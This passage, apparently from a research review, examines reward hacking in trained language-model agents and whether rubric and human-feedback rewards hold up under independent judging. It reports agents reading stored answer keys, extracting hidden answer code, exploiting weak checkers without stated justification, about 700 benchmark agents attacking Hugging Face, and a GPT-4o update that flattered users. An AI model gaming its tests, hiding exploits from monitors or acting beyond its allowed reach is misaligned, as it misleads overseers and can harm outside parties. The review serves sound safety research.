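Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% in the ordinary environment to 82.8% with all four protections, because the agents kept their command line and the files they needed. Thaman expects the protections to help less as models find subtler exploits.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the same problem in commercial systems that review contracts and code. Agents got a perfect score by reading stored answer keys, though their true success rate was 68%. Wahi solved this by running them in isolated environments without access to the keys. The paper is one engineer's field report, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how common it is.

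Optimization pressure is separate from task length. A developer can increase it by searching longer among an agent's attempts, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or by training the model for longer. In the *SpecBench* experiments, more search did not reliably close the gap between results on visible and held-out tests, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

In one such search, described by Wahi, a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the system kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the judge's entire rubric. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the version without a rubric.

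The most striking evidence on training comes from two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. On Thaman's benchmark, V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero exploited 13.9%. This is a problem for optimists because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards. Training against exact checkers may have improved R1-Zero's mathematics and code while also making it more inclined to exploit a weaker checker.

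The comparison doesn't establish this, because V3 had been fine-tuned on example responses, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat more because nobody taught it to follow instructions as an assistant would. Thaman calls the evidence observational and notes that the reasoning-focused models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had higher rates than their sibling models. Those models differ from their siblings in many other ways too.

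*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) directly tests whether exploitation grows with more training in a coding environment. Policies trained on easy problems hacked less than others, so the researchers doubled the training from 400 steps to 800 to see whether the hacking was only slower to develop. The hacking rate and performance stayed almost the same. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited planted patterns only on hard problems. The result doesn't show whether exploitation grows with task length, and no experiment here varies both task length and the amount of training.

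### How cheating changed a model's measured ability

Exploitation can also make it hard to tell what an agent can do. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software.

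The result depends almost entirely on how those runs count:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut hadn't existed, but counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

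The wide interval in the middle row hints that task length may matter. METR explains that discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of its informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have involved cheating. However, METR doesn't give separate cheating rates for short and long tasks, and it warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

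If models after GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. Thaman found that 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came without any stated justification, so a monitor looking for one would have missed them.

### Bad answers and unauthorized acts

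Benchmarks count events as exploits even though they differ greatly in how much harm they do. The o3 run that copied its answers from a nearby file produced a correct result and harmed nobody. The database that failed most of the held-out tests was bad work, but a developer who found out could throw it away. If an agent interferes with someone else's computer, throwing away its answer doesn't undo the damage.

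The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 belongs in this last group. OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and intended each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The agents expected the scorer to examine how they had obtained their results, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

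Many of these agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. That fits Thaman's explanation, since an agent with no honest solution has only exploits left to try. If impossible tasks also appeared in training, an accepted exploit would be the only way to earn a reward on them. GRPO would reinforce that exploit especially strongly if it were the only success in its group.

But the incident happened in an evaluation, where scores don't change a model's weights. So it shows how far some agents went for a score, but not whether such behavior becomes more common as training continues, which Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate did show for rubric grading. METR's investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during OpenAI's training. METR has since called for independent inquiries into agent misbehavior that would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced it,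 The Decoder reports. The incident also can't provide a rate by task length, because it was a single connected event in which agents influenced one another.

Average quality scores are nearly useless for detecting harm of this kind. If one run in 10,000 damages an outside system, a developer who runs the agent a million times would cause about 100 such incidents, but the average score would look the same. A drop in answer quality does show up in the average, because it affects many runs a little.

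The experiments that vary task length don't measure harm outside the task. Thaman's agents had no internet access, and *SpecBench* compares test results. The growth rates from these experiments apply to shortcuts and bad work inside the task, so we can't use them to estimate how the risk of something like the Hugging Face attack changes between a 20-step task and a 200-step one. Limiting what the agent can reach addresses that risk more directly than improving the rubric for its final answer.

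## Do the gains hold when independent people judge the work?

Language models graded most of the trained policies described so far, and a reference judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. People who had no part in producing the reward are a better check. The few studies that used such judges are fairly encouraging about finished pieces of work and less so about open-ended projects. Several of these studies tested commercial models, whose developers combine exact rewards, soft rewards and other kinds of training, so human ratings of their work can't isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

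### Professionals comparing finished work

The largest comparison comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *GDPval*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, the comparison worked like this:

1. A professional wrote the request, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.
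2. Each model produced three deliverables for the same request.
3. Three other professionals from that occupation compared each of the model's deliverables with the human one, without labels showing which was which.

This gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of them. Because ties count in the model's favor, a score of 50% is slightly below parity. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55% if a tenth of comparisons ended in a tie.

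The verdicts are noisy. Two professionals who graded the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok's outputs occasionally included its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other professionals reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 3% catastrophic, for example for a dangerously wrong diagnosis, and about 26% unfit for use. They thought another 23% were better than the human version.

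Without an exact checker, a person also has to spend time checking the work. A task took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes per attempt, but its win rate was 39%. If a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever its attempt isn't good enough, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

a saving of 11%. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

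GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and require only one response. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to figure out the context. Win rates also fell steadily as the time professionals needed for a task increased. The results are therefore a poor guide to long projects in which an agent has to decide what to do.

### Higher scores in 2026

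Scores have risen a lot since then. The 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 study) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Small score differences between these models probably mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below GPT-5.5, even though it is the same underlying model with additional computation, according to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5* (2026).

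The newer scores are evidence of human approval only if professionals made the comparisons, as they did in 2025. GDPval also has an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on output from capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues relate to models' tendency to favor their own responses. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. OpenAI published the 220 requests in 2025, so developers could have trained on similar tasks since then.

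Later benchmarks don't settle how models compare with professionals. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI benchmark with longer projects, but that result only compares two models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* also ranks models against each other, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 and Muse Wonder Full second at 1857. On the usual chess scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. Results also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against choosing tasks by their share of the economy, and the best model scores only 12% on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity.

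Even if professionals approved of GPT-5.5's work, soft rewards might not be the reason. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists the model's training methods as undisclosed, apart from general points such as the use of reinforcement learning to make it reason before responding. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reward came from exact checkers, rubrics or human feedback. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 did best on accuracy, including calculations, and Claude did best on layout. Exact rewards could plausibly have improved the calculations, but they are unlikely to have produced good slide design. Some gains also come without any training, since a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly raised its win rate by five points.

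### Research plans trained on rubrics

It is easier to attribute a gain when researchers take one model, train it only on a soft reward and compare it with the original. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this for research plans:

1. A language model read published papers and turned each one into a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan. A second model selected the best version and reduced its rubric to ten criteria.
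2. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan, with access to the rubric and the reference plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and keeping costs low.
4. The share of criteria met, minus a penalty for breaking the format or length rules, went into GRPO.

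In the human test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans by the trained and original models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of individual verdicts (not for 70% of goals, as stated in the abstract). On a scale from 1 to 10, the trained model's plans received an average rating of 7.89, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

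The trained model won 31 to 2 on goals where all three experts agreed. This adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model, all three would choose it on about 34 goals in 100 and reject it on about 3.

The experts didn't find the trained model's plans better in every respect:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
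| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Investigates more thoroughly | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The feasibility result matters because it confirms that the training judge was wrong. During training, that judge's scores for cost and effort improved, while the scores given by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, got worse. The experts' verdict on needless complexity agrees with Sonnet's scores. Such human confirmation of a reference judge is rare in this field.

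Goel and colleagues also used Sonnet's scores to decide when to stop training. The training judge's overall score kept rising, but Sonnet's began to diverge from it after about step 120, so they chose the checkpoint from step 100. The experts therefore approved of a policy from before the divergence and saw no plans from later in training. Goel and colleagues say that human experts would have to judge when to stop training a developer's most capable model, because no stronger model is available to do so.

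The gains transferred to stronger evaluators. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded plans for machine learning, medicine and recent papers from other fields. The relative improvements were 12% to 22% according to the abstract, but 10% to 15% according to the results section. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it seems to have learned something general about plans. But the jury used the same kind of rubric as the training judge, and Sonnet had already helped select both the rubrics and the checkpoint. The jury's majority verdicts also agreed only weakly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.30).

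These results are good evidence that a soft reward can produce gains that independent people recognize. But nobody carried out the plans, so a convincing plan that would fail in practice could still have won.

### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents do the research as well. The research questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and open web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference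 submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The humans repaired a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had started with reasonable ideas, dropped them after small and weak tests, and ended up reporting negative findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying only a few.

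The agents could also ask other models to review their drafts. Their own reviewer model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later emphasized. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer model could be used to train better research agents, but they also point out that these papers can't show whether this reviewer is reliable. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

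Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the results didn't support them. Some collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but the researchers' definition covered only deceiving the reviewer with an unsupported finding.

Two cases are very little evidence about how often agents fail. The two questions weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, two failures would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 78% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). The low scores and detailed reviews are more informative than the count of failures. So is a repeat of the second project, which used GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and had many of the same problems.

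The reviewers weren't fully independent either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and were coauthors of the study. Some of the study's lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. No human team attempted the questions under the same limits, so we don't know how many human teams would have produced an acceptable paper in six days.

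The results fit the explanation that the agents succeeded at the part of the work exact checkers can train and failed at the part that needs judgement, but they don't test it. Opus 4.8 is a released model with a mixed training history, and the failures could come from the soft rewards in its training, from too little training on long projects, or from the agent software.

### An update that passed its tests

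In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such models by fine-tuning on example responses and then using reinforcement learning with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

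A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen even if no signal gets worse:

| Response | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favors the balanced response with the first weights and the flattering one with the second. The change happens when user feedback reaches 40% of the total weight.

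Before the release, OpenAI's usual evaluations of the new version's skills and behavior generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

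The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

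The A/B test was a poor check, even though it used real users, most of whom had probably never rated the responses used in training. It measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked a response at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. New graders are of limited use if they judge by the criterion that the policy has learned to satisfy. The expert testers noticed the problem because they were looking for something other than whether users liked a response at the time.

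This case shows that a soft reward from people can fail in a released product, but not that soft rewards fail in general. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't isolated the effect of the user ratings. It also didn't publish a curve showing quality rising and then falling. OpenAI may have trained the update toward the wrong mix of goals from the start, in which case stopping training earlier would only have made the same fault milder.

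### What a clean comparison would need

To separate the effect of soft rewards from everything else, researchers would need to control the training themselves:

- They would start with one model and train copies of it on exact rewards, on soft rewards, on both and on neither, with the same amount of computation and several runs of each.
- They would use tasks that allow both kinds of reward, such as a financial report whose figures a program can check and whose advice it can't.
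- They would save the policies throughout training, including well after the training judge's score had leveled off.
- Professionals who had not written the rubrics or supplied the feedback would compare the work blind, without seeing the rubric.
- For some tasks, someone would use the work and record what happened, so that a report couldn't succeed just by looking convincing.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Chen, Lin and colleagues compared exact, soft and mixed rewards from the same starting model, but they used science questions with reference answers. Goel and colleagues used independent experts and a controlled starting point, but they did not train a policy on exact rewards, and their human test included only one trained checkpoint.

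The expert time required is an obstacle, though not always a large one. Suppose experts compare work from the best checkpoint with work from a later one. If they prefer the earlier work 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 45 minutes each, that is almost 600 hours, compared with 225 for Goel and colleagues' whole study. If they prefer the earlier work 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons are enough, which would take less than 40 hours. A small study could therefore check the steep declines in Yang and colleagues' science runs, but the small declines in medicine would need a much larger one.
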